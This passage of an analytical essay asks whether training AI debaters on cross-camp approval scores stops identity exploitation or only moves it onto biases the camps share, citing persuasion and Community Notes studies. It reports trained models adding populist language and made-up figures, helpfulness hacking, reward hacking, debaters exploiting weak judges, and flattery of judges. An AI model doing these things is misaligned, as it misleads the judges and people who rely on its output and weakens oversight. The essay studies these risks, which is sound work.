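Later experiments found anti-elite rhetoric less persuasive. In March 2022, researchers showed 8,890 British voters a fictional candidate arguing for or against one of nine policies. Half the arguments praised hard-working British people and attacked out-of-touch politicians or bureaucrats, and the other half made the same case without the praise or the attacks. On average, the populist arguments changed voters' views of the policy no more than the plain ones did.

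That average combines two opposite reactions. The populist arguments did better than the plain ones among people who already liked the candidate, and worse among people who didn't. They also lowered the candidate's ratings, mainly among voters without populist attitudes. Two American experiments with fictional candidates similarly found that populist rhetoric did little or nothing to win people over.

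Etelson and Abbott (2026) are more optimistic. In *Why the Democrats' Path Back to Power Runs Through the Kitchen Table*, they argue from a new messaging study that economic populism works best in rural America and beyond. But economic populism comes with economic policies, so voters may like the promise of better pay more than the attack on the rich. The British experiment is better evidence about the rhetoric because it kept the policy the same in both versions.

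A candidate who attacks politicians is a politician too, and some voters may find that hypocritical. An AI debater has no career to protect and only has to win the verdict, so losing personal goodwill matters less for it than for a candidate. Judges could still vote against the debater if the attack makes its other claims seem less reliable.

The British result also suggests that distrust of elites can divide each camp, as trust in institutions seems to have done among Community Notes raters. Suppose the appeal moves the half of each camp's judges who distrust elites by +0.8, but puts off the other half, who move by −0.4. The lowest-camp score is then 0.2, a mild success, even though half of each camp disliked the appeal. If the trusting judges had moved by −1.0 instead, the average in both camps would have been −0.1.

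### Discrediting the experts

Unlike flattery of the nation, an attack on elites can make judges ignore the opponent's evidence, because that evidence often comes from people with degrees and official jobs, such as those who measure land prices or assess security risks.

The surveys by Uscinski and colleagues include three statements about people who supply evidence: that ordinary people's opinions rank above those of experts and politicians, that highly educated people don't really understand how the world works, and that nobody can trust official government accounts. The factor analysis gave each statement a *loading* on the left-right dimension, which measures how closely agreement follows that dimension. A positive loading means that agreement leans right. The loadings were 0.17 for the statement about experts, 0.25 for the one about the highly educated and 0.04 for the one about official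 accounts.

In 2019, contempt for the highly educated was slightly stronger on the right, while distrust of official accounts hardly differed between left and right. A debater trying to dismiss a government-funded university study would lose fewer left-wing judges by calling it an official account than by mocking professors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ban's opponent cites three reports. The land registry finds that foreign companies own 1% of the country's fields, a university attributes most of the rise in land prices to cheap credit, and a military review concludes that the government can already block sales near bases. Each report moves both camps 0.3 toward the opponent, for a total of 0.9. The ban's supporter replies, "Experts like these told your parents that the factory was safe." If the judges then halve the weight they give all three reports, the supporter gains 0.45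 without answering any of them.

More generally, if the opponent's pieces of expert evidence are worth e₁, e₂ and so on in a camp, and the remark makes judges there ignore a fraction d of that worth, the supporter gains

d × (e₁ + e₂ + …)

A debater gains more from the appeal when the opponent has more evidence. With five such reports instead of three, the same remark would gain 0.75. The appeal therefore does the most damage to the debater who has done the most research, and a cross-group score doesn't prevent this if both camps discount the reports equally.

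Judges sometimes have good reason to discount an expert, as they did with the tobacco company's study. But in the farmland debate, the remark leads judges to give less weight to three institutions that have only their authority in common. The opponent can ask what is wrong with the registry's count, or show the judges a title deed they can read themselves. The university's study is harder to defend this way, because few judges can check a statistical model of land prices.

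The evidence that people respond this way is weak. Uscinski and colleagues found that people with stronger anti-establishment orientations were more likely to agree that climate change is a hoax by corrupt scientists and politicians, even after controlling for left-right differences. But many of those people probably held both views long before the survey. The researchers also speculate that the orientation affects whether people accept official information. To find out whether one sentence about elites can make a judge disregard a land survey, someone would have to show judges from both camps the same debate with and without that sentence.

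### One sentence, two enemies

An attack on "the elite" can unite two camps even when they have different people in mind. Walpole's enemies, by contrast, disliked the same man for different reasons.

Neuner notes that "the elite" may refer to politicians, intellectuals or people with economic power. Germany's AfD and Britain's UKIP, two right-wing populist parties, usually used it in their statements to mean the established parties and the European Union. Neuner expected people to interpret a vague phrase differently from one another, but to draw similar conclusions about a speaker who named a specific group. He tested phrases such as "corrupt elites" and "out-of-touch bureaucrats" on Americans in 2024 and Britons in 2025. The phrases made fictional politicians seem more hostile to elites, and some wordings also changed what participants inferred about the politicians' wider ideology.

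Americans on the left and right tend to suspect different elites. Uscinski and colleagues asked whether the richest 1% control the government and the economy for their own benefit, and whether a "deep state" operates secretly inside the government. A stronger anti-establishment orientation predicted agreement with both claims, with regression coefficients of 0.74 and 0.87 respectively. Being further right predicted less belief in control by the 1% (−0.31) and more belief in the deep state (+0.21).

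People high in anti-establishment orientation were also more likely to believe accusations that the two parties make against each other, such as the claims that Barack Obama had faked his citizenship and that Republicans had stolen the presidential elections of 2000, 2004 and 2016.

In the farmland debate, the ban's supporter might close by saying, "The people who run things will never have to live off this land, and they will sell it out from under you." A left-wing judge may take "the people who run things" to mean billionaires and the bankers who arrange their deals, while a right-wing judge may think of officials in the capital and the professors who advise them. The table uses invented shifts in log-odds to compare this wording with two that name the culprits.

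| Who is selling the land | Left camp | Right camp | Pooled score (average shift) | Lowest-camp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Billionaires" | +1.4 | +0.1 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| "Officials and professors" | −0.2 | +1.3 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| "The people who run things" | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each camp responds more strongly to its own enemy than to the vague phrase "the people who run things." The debater gets its best pooled score by naming billionaires, but its best lowest-camp score by using the vague phrase, which also scores higher than the sound reasons. Switching to the lowest-camp score here makes the accusation harder to check, because the opponent could look up which billionaires had sold land, but no record can show whether "the people who run things" did.

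Real judges might not reward vagueness this much. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no stable advantage for ambiguous statements on Polis, and a judge might reasonably find the closing sentence empty. But Polis participants were voting on proposals, where vagueness leaves people unsure what they would get. Listeners can accept a vague accusation more easily, because they only have to think of somebody to resent.

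The opponent's best reply is to ask who "they" are. The supporter may lose the right's interest by answering "billionaires", or the left's by answering "officials". Naming both would give each camp its own enemy but might offend judges who work in a ministry or admire a successful founder. The opponent needs another turn to ask the question, so the sentence is safest in the closing speech.

The opponent could also use a remaining turn to ask how the ban would affect the elite each camp has in mind. A ban on foreign companies would still let the country's own billionaires buy every field, with fewer rival bidders. It would also give officials the job of deciding which companies count as foreign. The ban could therefore benefit the elite that each camp meant to vote against.

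## What AI systems learn when trained to win over an audience

A speechwriter who thinks of the line about "the people who run things" can leave it out on principle. Nothing in an AI debater's training corresponds to that decision, because training rewards whatever wins. Whether the debater learns to attack elites or foreigners depends on whether speeches with those attacks win slightly more often than other speeches.

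### Training on simulated votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 8 billion parameters each), to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches, social media posts and campaign speeches. For each speech, a model read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote one paragraph for voters, with instructions to be compelling but stay faithful to the biography.

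GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the voters by playing 20 personas, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two speeches written from the same biography, commented on them and voted for one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model to imitate only the speech that most personas preferred. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the personas' comments.

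Afterwards, GPT-4o checked 1,024 speeches about new candidates for populist language and for figures that the biography did not contain.

| Model and training | Vote share against the untrained model | Speeches flagged as populist | Speeches with added figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
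| Llama, untrained | 50% | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

Training for votes made both models more populist and more likely to invent figures, although nobody had asked for either. Populism can explain only part of the gain in votes. Rejection fine-tuning raised the share of populist speeches by 3.3 percentage points for Qwen. Even if becoming populist raised a speech's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, that would add at most 1.7 points to Qwen's vote share, which rose by 2.4. For Llama, populism could account for at most 0.7 of the 4.2 points gained. The models must also have learned other ways to please the personas, unless speeches that were already populist became much more so.

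Training of this kind can turn an audience's slight preference into a model's habit. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of a model's speeches, and a speech with the phrase beats one without it 60% of the time. If the model writes speeches in pairs, both contain the phrase in 4% of pairs and exactly one does in 32%. The phrase then appears in 4% + 0.6 × 32% = 23.2% of the winning speeches. A model that copied the winners perfectly would use it in 23.2% of its next speeches, and in more than half after eight rounds. El and Zou made a single pass over the winning speeches, which may be one reason the increases they found were small.

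The AI systems were rewarded for winning the majority's preference, a kind of pooled score. Training on a lowest-camp score, which counts only a speech's support in the camp that likes it least, would spread different phrases. Suppose 20 left-wing judges and 10 right-wing judges compare two speeches, one of which contains a partisan phrase. If 14 judges on the left and 3 on the right prefer the speech with the phrase, it wins by 17 votes to 13. Under the lowest-camp score, the speeches tie because each has the support of 30% of its less favorable camp, so the phrase gains nothing. A phrase that helped a speech win 60% of each camp would still give it a 60% to 40% victory, so that phrase would keep spreading.

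El and Zou's example of populism would probably do badly if it were scored across rival camps. Before training, the model called its candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", a partisan appeal that a panel with a left camp should discourage. But GPT-4o was also checking for phrases such as "the system is broken", which name no party and could appeal to both camps. The figures combine the two kinds, so they don't show how much of the increase would remain under a cross-group score.

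El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The share of populist speeches rose by an average of 19.3% relative to the untrained models, about twice the 9.8% rise with the first audience. Llama's share, for example, went from 20.9% to 23.9% under rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou suggest that populist language may appeal "broadly across demographic strata". This hints that it could also do well under a cross-group score, but rich and poor voters are not rival camps, and the profiles did not mention a party.

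No real voters read the speeches either. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to what the simulation had predicted. That match makes the simulated shoppers more credible, but it is weaker evidence for the simulated voters, because people may judge a phone case and a candidate for Congress quite differently.

### Rewarding predicted approval from both camps

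Li and colleagues propose training a model to write Community Notes through *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, which would replace the majority's preference with predicted cross-camp approval. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would rate a draft note. A program would then combine those predictions into an expected note intercept, the part of a note's approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and training would reward the writing model for raising it.

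Li and colleagues warn that this could lead to *helpfulness hacking*, in which a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores becomes very good at writing notes that are persuasive, emotionally resonant and apparently neutral, but wrong. This can happen wherever inaccurate notes can earn high ratings. They think the risk could grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

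They also warn that a model trained only to raise the predicted score would quickly find a "safe, bland optimum", an inoffensive style that nobody dislikes enough to reject. They suggest also rewarding notes that are stylistically new or try a different framing. This could make the notes less dull, but trying new framings could also lead a model to a prejudice that both camps share.

A model could make both mistakes in the same sentence. In the farmland debate, it might write, "Companies from that country have not always respected the communities in which they operate." The sentence is mild and gives neither camp anything to object to, but it is too vague to check and encourages judges to hold one company responsible for what others did.

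### AI writers on Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, while human raters still decide which ones the public sees. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) entered their own system, which searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and drafted one if so. They refined its instructions and steps over a month but did not train the underlying model on ratings. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

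Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. On a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. A score based on the least persuaded camp would therefore have shown almost no improvement. The notes may have done well with the other camps because of their more neutral language and better sources, which raters credited in their tags. The advantage was greatest on topics such as health and conspiracy theories, where a writer can usually cite an established authority.

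The AI notes reached the public less often than the human notes (13.1% compared with 18.0%). Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. The AI system had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18).

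X's own system comes closer to the training that Li and colleagues proposed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which drafts notes with two language models. One of them, CN Grok, was post-trained on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the draft that raters are most likely to find helpful. Other programs reject weak drafts, and another deletes published notes that raters score poorly.

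In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that raters approved for public display, while using 22% of the ratings. X also lets more successful AI writers publish more notes. A writer whose approved notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its recent output may publish 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may publish 500. So even if nobody trained a model on the ratings, the writers that win cross-camp approval would come to supply most of the AI notes.

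These results suggest that training AI writers to win approval from both camps doesn't make their notes extremely bland. An empty note would have little chance of being chosen over the alternatives, and Li and Bakker's raters praised sources as well as tone. But the Community Writer's results don't show what a model learns from approval alone. Its classifier checks whether notes address the post's claims without adding an opinion. X also requires new AI writers to show that almost all their links work and that almost none of their notes are abusive. A hostile remark about a foreign country might have pleased both camps, but these checks could have removed it before anyone rated it.

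Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate. That is encouraging, but health claims are easier to check than much of the farmland debate.

### More claims or better ones

The most persuasive AI systems tested on people have relied mainly on information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

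The AI systems' human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points beyond that (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight more hours practising with a coaching tool. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the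 variation in persuasive effect.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, accounting for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These are associations, so Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim persuades people a little or a long list makes the case look strong. Either way, a debater could learn to produce claims faster than anyone can check them.

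If judges in every camp credit claims whether or not they are true, that is also a shared bias, though one unrelated to identity. The AI advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, including political ones, so a cross-group score would probably not discourage AI systems from making claims without regard to their truth.

Debate has two protections that these conversations lacked: a length limit on speeches and an opponent who can tell the judge that a figure is false. Limiting length removed the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters. But the opponent has a length limit too, and refuting a one-line claim can take a paragraph.

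### Judges who already hold a view

Models can adapt to a judge even without being trained to do so. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their positions on moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 on which the models' answers stayed consistent. Before a debate, they gave a model a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a judge described as vindictive. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favor over the one they had originally taken.

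The debaters were less persuasive when they flattered the judge than when they defended the position they had originally given. But the judge was another language model, which the researchers had told to stay objective and had not given the personality they described to the debaters. The experiment therefore tested whether debaters flatter a judge they expect to be biased. It could not test whether the flattery works or whether debate corrects the bias.

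When a question divides the rival camps on a panel, a debater can't choose a side that suits everyone. It can when the camps lean the same way, as they might about banning farmland sales to a distrusted foreign state. If each debater may choose its side, both might support the ban, leaving nobody to argue for the foreign buyers.

Flattery would matter less if debate corrected judges' mistakes anyway. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the participants started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy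 went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

Debate corrected some people but left more than four in ten with the wrong answer, on subjects where they had little reason to care who was right. A false belief about aircraft is probably easier to give up than one that marks a person as loyal to a camp. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, where beliefs were closer to politics, people with mainstream views gained more than sceptics.

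AI judges did worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. Debate lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges given these instructions from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of these judges may have been following the instruction to hold the belief instead of weighing the arguments.

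In another test, seven AI judges discussed a debate before giving their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. When the judges were a mixture of models playing varied personas, those in the minority gave up right answers less often (11.1%) and corrected wrong ones more often (27.8%).

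Most training runs would need AI systems to stand in for human judges. El and Zou used one model to simulate all 20 of their voters. If one model plays both the left and right camps, the simulated camps share all of that model's weaknesses, including some that the human camps do not share. A debater trained on their verdicts could get a high cross-group score by learning which arguments that model favors.

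Researchers have also trained debaters on questions with known answers, and Carro and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge and found that the same training raised accuracy on mathematical problems and taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

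### What a debater would probably learn

Nobody appears to have trained debaters on a cross-group score. Predictions that such a debater would become bland, find better evidence or exploit shared biases are therefore all based on studies of something else.

Blandness looks the least likely. An inoffensive note can be acceptable to enough people to succeed, but a debater has to beat an opponent, and an empty speech doesn't shift an evenly split camp. In the farmland table, such a speech would score 0, compared with 0.5 for the sound reasons. Blandness could still be the best choice when every strong argument offends one camp and the camps share no prejudice. In the speed camera debate, for instance, a debater might replace a privacy argument that drives the left away with a pleasant remark about safety.

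There is more support for the idea that AI debaters learn to offer better evidence. Raters from different camps rewarded good sources, human judges became more accurate after debates, and the persuaders who beat world champions did so with information. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that human persuaders who relied on stories, their listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. Nearly all these findings come from settings where someone could check the claims, and people often failed to tell true claims from false ones. A debater might therefore learn to offer more evidence without improving its quality.

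The case for shared-bias appeals is weaker but harder to dismiss. El and Zou found that models used more populist language when rewarded for votes, and Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models shift toward a judge's presumed views. Neither experiment used a panel drawn from rival camps. The effects of identity appeals on people are also small. Bos and colleagues found that blaming politicians produced a gain equivalent to about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the later British experiment found no gain on average.

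Even a small persuasive effect can matter once further claims add little. In the data from Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each claim added less than the one before. Limiting the AI system to 12 claims instead of 37 reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. On a logarithmic curve through those two results, a thirteenth claim adds about 0.3 points and a thirty-eighth about 0.1. If a hostile remark added even half a point in both camps, training would favour it over either claim. This comparison is rough, because it combines results from very different experiments and assumes that the claims caused the persuasion.

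The debater will therefore most likely argue mainly from evidence and add a shared prejudice where it loses few points by doing so. How soon it does this should depend on the question. It could fill several speeches with sales records and interest rates when asked whether foreign purchases have raised land prices. It would run out of facts much sooner when asked whether a nation should let outsiders own its soil at all, and would then be more likely to use the line about people who have never wished the country well.

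## Does the score only relocate identity exploitation?

If a debater attacks a foreign state whenever it runs short of facts, a cross-group score may seem to have achieved nothing. The debater has stopped setting left against right and now sets both against somebody else. The *relocation claim* is that a cross-group score moves identity exploitation from partisan biases to shared ones without reducing it. As an argument, it has six premises:

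1. The score rewards whatever moves every camp.
2. The camps share biases that bear on the questions under debate.
3. Appeals to those biases move judges more than relevant reasons do.
4. A trained debater finds these appeals.
5. The opponent cannot cancel them.
6. The total amount of exploitation does not fall.

Premises 1 to 5 would show that exploitation persists, but they could all be true even if a debater that used to win nine debates in ten through identity appeals now wins only one in ten that way. The conclusion that the score *only* relocates exploitation therefore also requires premise 6.

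### Do the camps share a bias that the score rewards?

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because the formulas contain only votes and the voters' groups or viewpoints. A defender of the score could object that the judges have instructions to vote for the better argument, so a speech that wins over both camps has already withstood scrutiny from each. The score should work that way, but a judge can still vote out of dislike, and Ovadya and Thorburn point out that approval across a divide requires only positive feeling, which people can have while disagreeing about the facts.

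Premise 2 is easier to attack. Some biases that look shared actually divide the camps. For example, reading about foreign enemies made Republicans less open to a Democrat's estimate. Others have no bearing on the question being debated, so a debater arguing about speed cameras would gain little by appealing to hostility toward a foreign state.

However, a debater needs only one shared bias per question, and distrust of politicians applies to many questions. In October 2019, Italy's lower house voted to cut the number of members of parliament from 945 to 600, with 553 of 569 deputies in favour. Two populist parties had proposed the cut to save money, and *The Populist Dynamic* (Galasso, Morelli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as strongly anti-establishment. In a referendum the following year, 70% of voters approved it, though this doesn't prove that they were biased. Some surely had good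 reasons, since a smaller parliament might work faster. But the two votes show that a proposal hostile to politicians can win support from rival parties, and even from politicians themselves.

### Do the appeals work, and would training find them?

Premise 3 goes further than the evidence. The measured effects of blaming politicians are tiny, and the AI systems that out-argued champion debaters did so with information. Researchers disagree about whether some well-known identity appeals work. Mendelberg's *Racial Priming Revived* reviews the dispute over subtle racial messages in American politics. The largest study at the time had found no effect, while 17 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total had found that racial cues change how people form political opinions.

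Community Notes offers some support for the view that reasons win, since raters across the political spectrum preferred the better-sourced AI notes. But the advantage Li and Bakker measured was largest among moderates and shrank toward both extremes. Their coefficients imply that it disappears at about 0.55 on the right and 1.0 on the left, on a viewpoint scale where anyone beyond 0.15 in either direction counts as leaning left or right. A panel of committed partisans might therefore reward good sourcing less than a panel of mild ones would, though it wouldn't necessarily reward prejudice more.

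The relocation claim can hold without premise 3, because an appeal doesn't need to be more persuasive than the reasons if a debater can add it to them. But the claim is then weaker, since an appeal worth 0.1 in log-odds changes which side a camp favours only if the other side was ahead on reasons by less than 0.1. Shared-bias appeals could therefore appear in most speeches but change the outcome of few debates.

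Premise 4, that a trained debater finds the appeals, might be false. The developer may already have trained the model not to insult foreigners, or training may end before the model tries the right phrase.

However, a shared bias is in one respect easier to learn to exploit than a partisan one. A line about "the law-and-order crowd" wins votes from a mostly progressive panel and loses them from a mostly conservative one, so the debater has to identify the panel's leaning. The line about the foreign state earns a similar small gain from both panels, so training reinforces it whichever panel is judging.

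A debater can also choose which points to dispute, and so which questions the judges must answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people rarely face. Even if judges were wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. In the farmland debate, a supporter of the ban who is losing on land prices could shift the dispute to whether anyone should trust the foreign state. Even if the judges had weighed the price data well, they would then have to answer a question about a state that both camps resent.

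### What the opponent can do

Both debaters can appeal to the judges' shared biases, and two equally strong appeals would cancel out, as two patriotic closing speeches might. This conflicts with premise 5, which is that the opponent can't cancel these appeals.

A shared bias also does not make the verdict wrong when it favours the side with the better reasons. It only inflates that side's margin. Errors should therefore occur mainly in close debates, and only where the bias favours the side with the worse reasons.

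These errors may not be spread evenly among the people whom the verdicts affect. Suppose a panel hears 100 debates about whether to allow particular purchases by foreign companies, and the companies have the better case in 30. If hostility to foreigners decided every debate, the verdict would still be right 70 times, but the companies would lose all 30 cases they deserved to win. A panel's error rate can therefore be low even when every error harms the same group.

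The opponent's other option is to expose the appeal. The most informative experiments come from American elections. Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015), in *Countering Implicit Appeals*, told white Americans about a fictional Senate candidate, Michael Wells, whose rival had released an advertisement showing Wells next to the mug shot of a criminal he had pardoned. The researchers varied whether each man was black or white. Wells then replied in one of several ways, and they measured how much participants' support for him increased.

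In the main experiment, which had 766 participants, Wells gained support by calling the advertisement an attempt to stir up racial fears, but only if he was white and the criminal was black. Calling the advertisement divisive without mentioning race didn't help in any version. Explaining the pardon worked more reliably. Wells said the trial judge had recommended it and a bipartisan parole board had voted for it 5–0. This helped him in three of the four racial combinations. In the fourth, where both men were black, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. When he both explained the pardon and called the attack racial, he gained support in all three combinations that included a black man.

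This is encouraging for debate because it suggests an opponent can answer an identity appeal with relevant reasons. In the farmland debate, the opponent might do better by showing that officials can already block sales near military bases than by accusing the supporter of xenophobia.

But Wells's explanation relied on the authority of a judge and a board, the kind of authority that an anti-elite appeal attacks. The rival also had no chance to respond, as real rivals do. After Barack Obama suggested in 2008 that an advertisement was meant to scare voters because he didn't look like earlier presidents, John McCain's campaign accused him of playing the race card. The experiment also set the contest inside the participant's own party, so it doesn't show whether the same reply would work in two rival camps.

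When Wells was black, he gained nothing from the reply that named the prejudice against him. A debater that has to defend a disliked party might have a similar problem. If the ban's opponent says that the foreign companies have broken no laws, judges may think it is advocating for the foreign state and distrust the rest of the speech. This is an extrapolation, because Wells was defending himself and an AI debater would be defending somebody else.

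Galasso and colleagues tested replies to an anti-elite appeal during the Italian referendum. In 200 municipalities, they showed one of two 30-second video ads opposing the cut, using material from a real campaign committee. The first ad explained that the savings would be negligible and that parliament would represent people less well. The second accused the populist politicians behind the cut of proposing it to hide their opportunistic or illegal behaviour.

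The factual advertisement reduced the share of eligible voters who backed the cut by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The accusation reduced it by a statistically significant 1.6 points. The difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that blame works better than facts. Both worked mainly by keeping people from voting, and a judge who has to return a verdict can't abstain.

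The campaign also did harm later. In the 2022 national election, the municipalities that had seen the advertisements gave more support to Brothers of Italy, a different populist party, and less to both the traditional parties and the populists who had proposed the cut. A 2023 survey found less trust in political institutions there. If AI debaters learned to answer every attack on one elite with an attack on another, the attacks might cancel out in the verdict and still leave the judges more distrustful.

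*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* introduced short videos that explain five manipulative techniques, including scapegoating, before people encounter them. The videos used humorous, nonpolitical examples so that viewers wouldn't become defensive. A debater can't choose such examples, because it has to expose the technique in the middle of the dispute that the judges care about.

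*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested newer videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Participants watched either a warning about a technique such as scapegoating or Lionel Messi's football highlights, then rated how manipulative various headlines were from 1 to 7. One scapegoating headline blamed teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses, and its neutral counterpart gave a figure for how common the addiction is. Those who watched Messi rated the scapegoating headlines 4.49 on average and the neutral ones 3.86, a small difference. A 50-second warning about scapegoating widened the gap by only 0.08 standard deviations, and a 20-second warning had no significant effect.

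The longer warning improved judgments among participants with moderate or high political tolerance, but it did not clearly help the least tolerant, who may be the most open to scapegoating.

Even these small gains may not hold outside a questionnaire. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, a warning about emotional manipulation made people engage less with manipulative posts only when the researchers had made up every post to be emotionally manipulative. The warning made no difference in feeds with real tweets. A judge reading a debate should be paying closer attention than someone scrolling through a feed, and the opponent can point out a manipulative sentence. But a real speech mixes such sentences with evidence, much as a real feed mixes manipulative posts with ordinary ones.

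Debate also has a limit that better rebuttals can't remove. Irving, one of the method's inventors, has commented that debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, that longer process can give the wrong answer, and so can a debate that reproduces it faithfully. Irving adds that some forms of debate may still withstand some kinds of systematic error.

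Premise 5 is therefore too strong. Opponents can sometimes cancel an appeal, especially when they have facts that answer it directly. The argument that exploitation persists needs only the weaker premise that opponents don't reliably cancel these appeals, which the experiments support.

### Is there less exploitation in total?

The word "only" depends on premise 6, which has the least support. The simplest objection is that a cross-group score doesn't create any new appeals. An appeal that moves every camp toward the debater also raises the average, so a pooled score would have rewarded it too. Switching to a cross-group score leaves those appeals available but stops rewarding partisan ones.

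Suppose judges have ten biases, seven partisan and three shared, and each is useful on a random 10% of questions. Under a pooled score that rewarded exploiting all ten, a debater could exploit at least one bias on 65% of questions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only the three shared biases still work under the cross-camp score, the figure falls to 27% (1 − 0.9³). That is still a problem, but the cross-camp score has removed more than half of the opportunities.

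A defender of the relocation claim can reply that shared biases may be useful on more questions than partisan ones. If one of the three is distrust of elites, and it is useful on 60% of questions rather than 10%, changing the score lowers the figure only from 85% to 68%. The debater may also use the remaining appeals more often than before. For example, when good reasons divide the camps, a weak attack on an outsider may become the best speech available.

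The answer also depends on whether one counts the judges an identity appeal moves or the net votes it gains. Suppose each camp in the farmland debate has 50 judges, and 25 in each support the ban before the closing speech. With the shifts invented earlier, the partisan appeal would raise support to 44 on the left and lower it to 20 on the right. At least 24 judges would change sides, for a net gain of 14 votes. The common-enemy appeal would raise support to about 32 in each camp. Only about 15 judges would change sides, but nearly all of them would move toward the debater, so the net gain would be about 15.

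Exploitation has fallen by more than a third if the wrong is in manipulating people, but it hasn't fallen at all if only the verdict matters.

The first view deserves some weight. Training on a pooled score could teach AI systems to write speeches that insult half their audience, and people outside the panel might read those speeches too. A cross-group score would discourage this even if it didn't improve the verdicts. Partisan biases are also probably among the strongest that judges have, so removing the reward for appealing to them should help most on domestic questions such as speed cameras, where the camps blame each other and have no obvious outsider to blame.

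On the farmland question, the score is more likely to change the target of exploitation than the amount. Even if a cross-group score reduced the number of exploited judges, it could still make matters worse if the new targets were less able to do anything about it or if people trusted the verdict more.

### Thirty villages and one more

This thought experiment shows how a rule can treat two camps equally and harm a minority outside them. A county has 31 villages of the same size. Most people in 15 villages belong to the left camp, and most people in another 15 belong to the right. A small religious community that both camps find odd lives in the last village. Every year, the county has to put its waste dump beside one of the villages. Relevant reasons, such as soil and traffic, never favour one village over another.

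Two AI debaters each name a village, and a panel chooses between them. The county draws the judges by lot from the two camps, so the left has a majority in some years and the right in others. Nobody from the religious community is on the panel.

Under a pooled score, a debater can win by naming a village from the smaller camp on that year's panel and insulting its residents. Over ten years, five left-wing villages and five right-wing villages each get the dump once. Under a lowest-camp score, an insult to either camp fails. Naming the religious community's village loses the debater no support in either camp, so the dump goes there all ten years.

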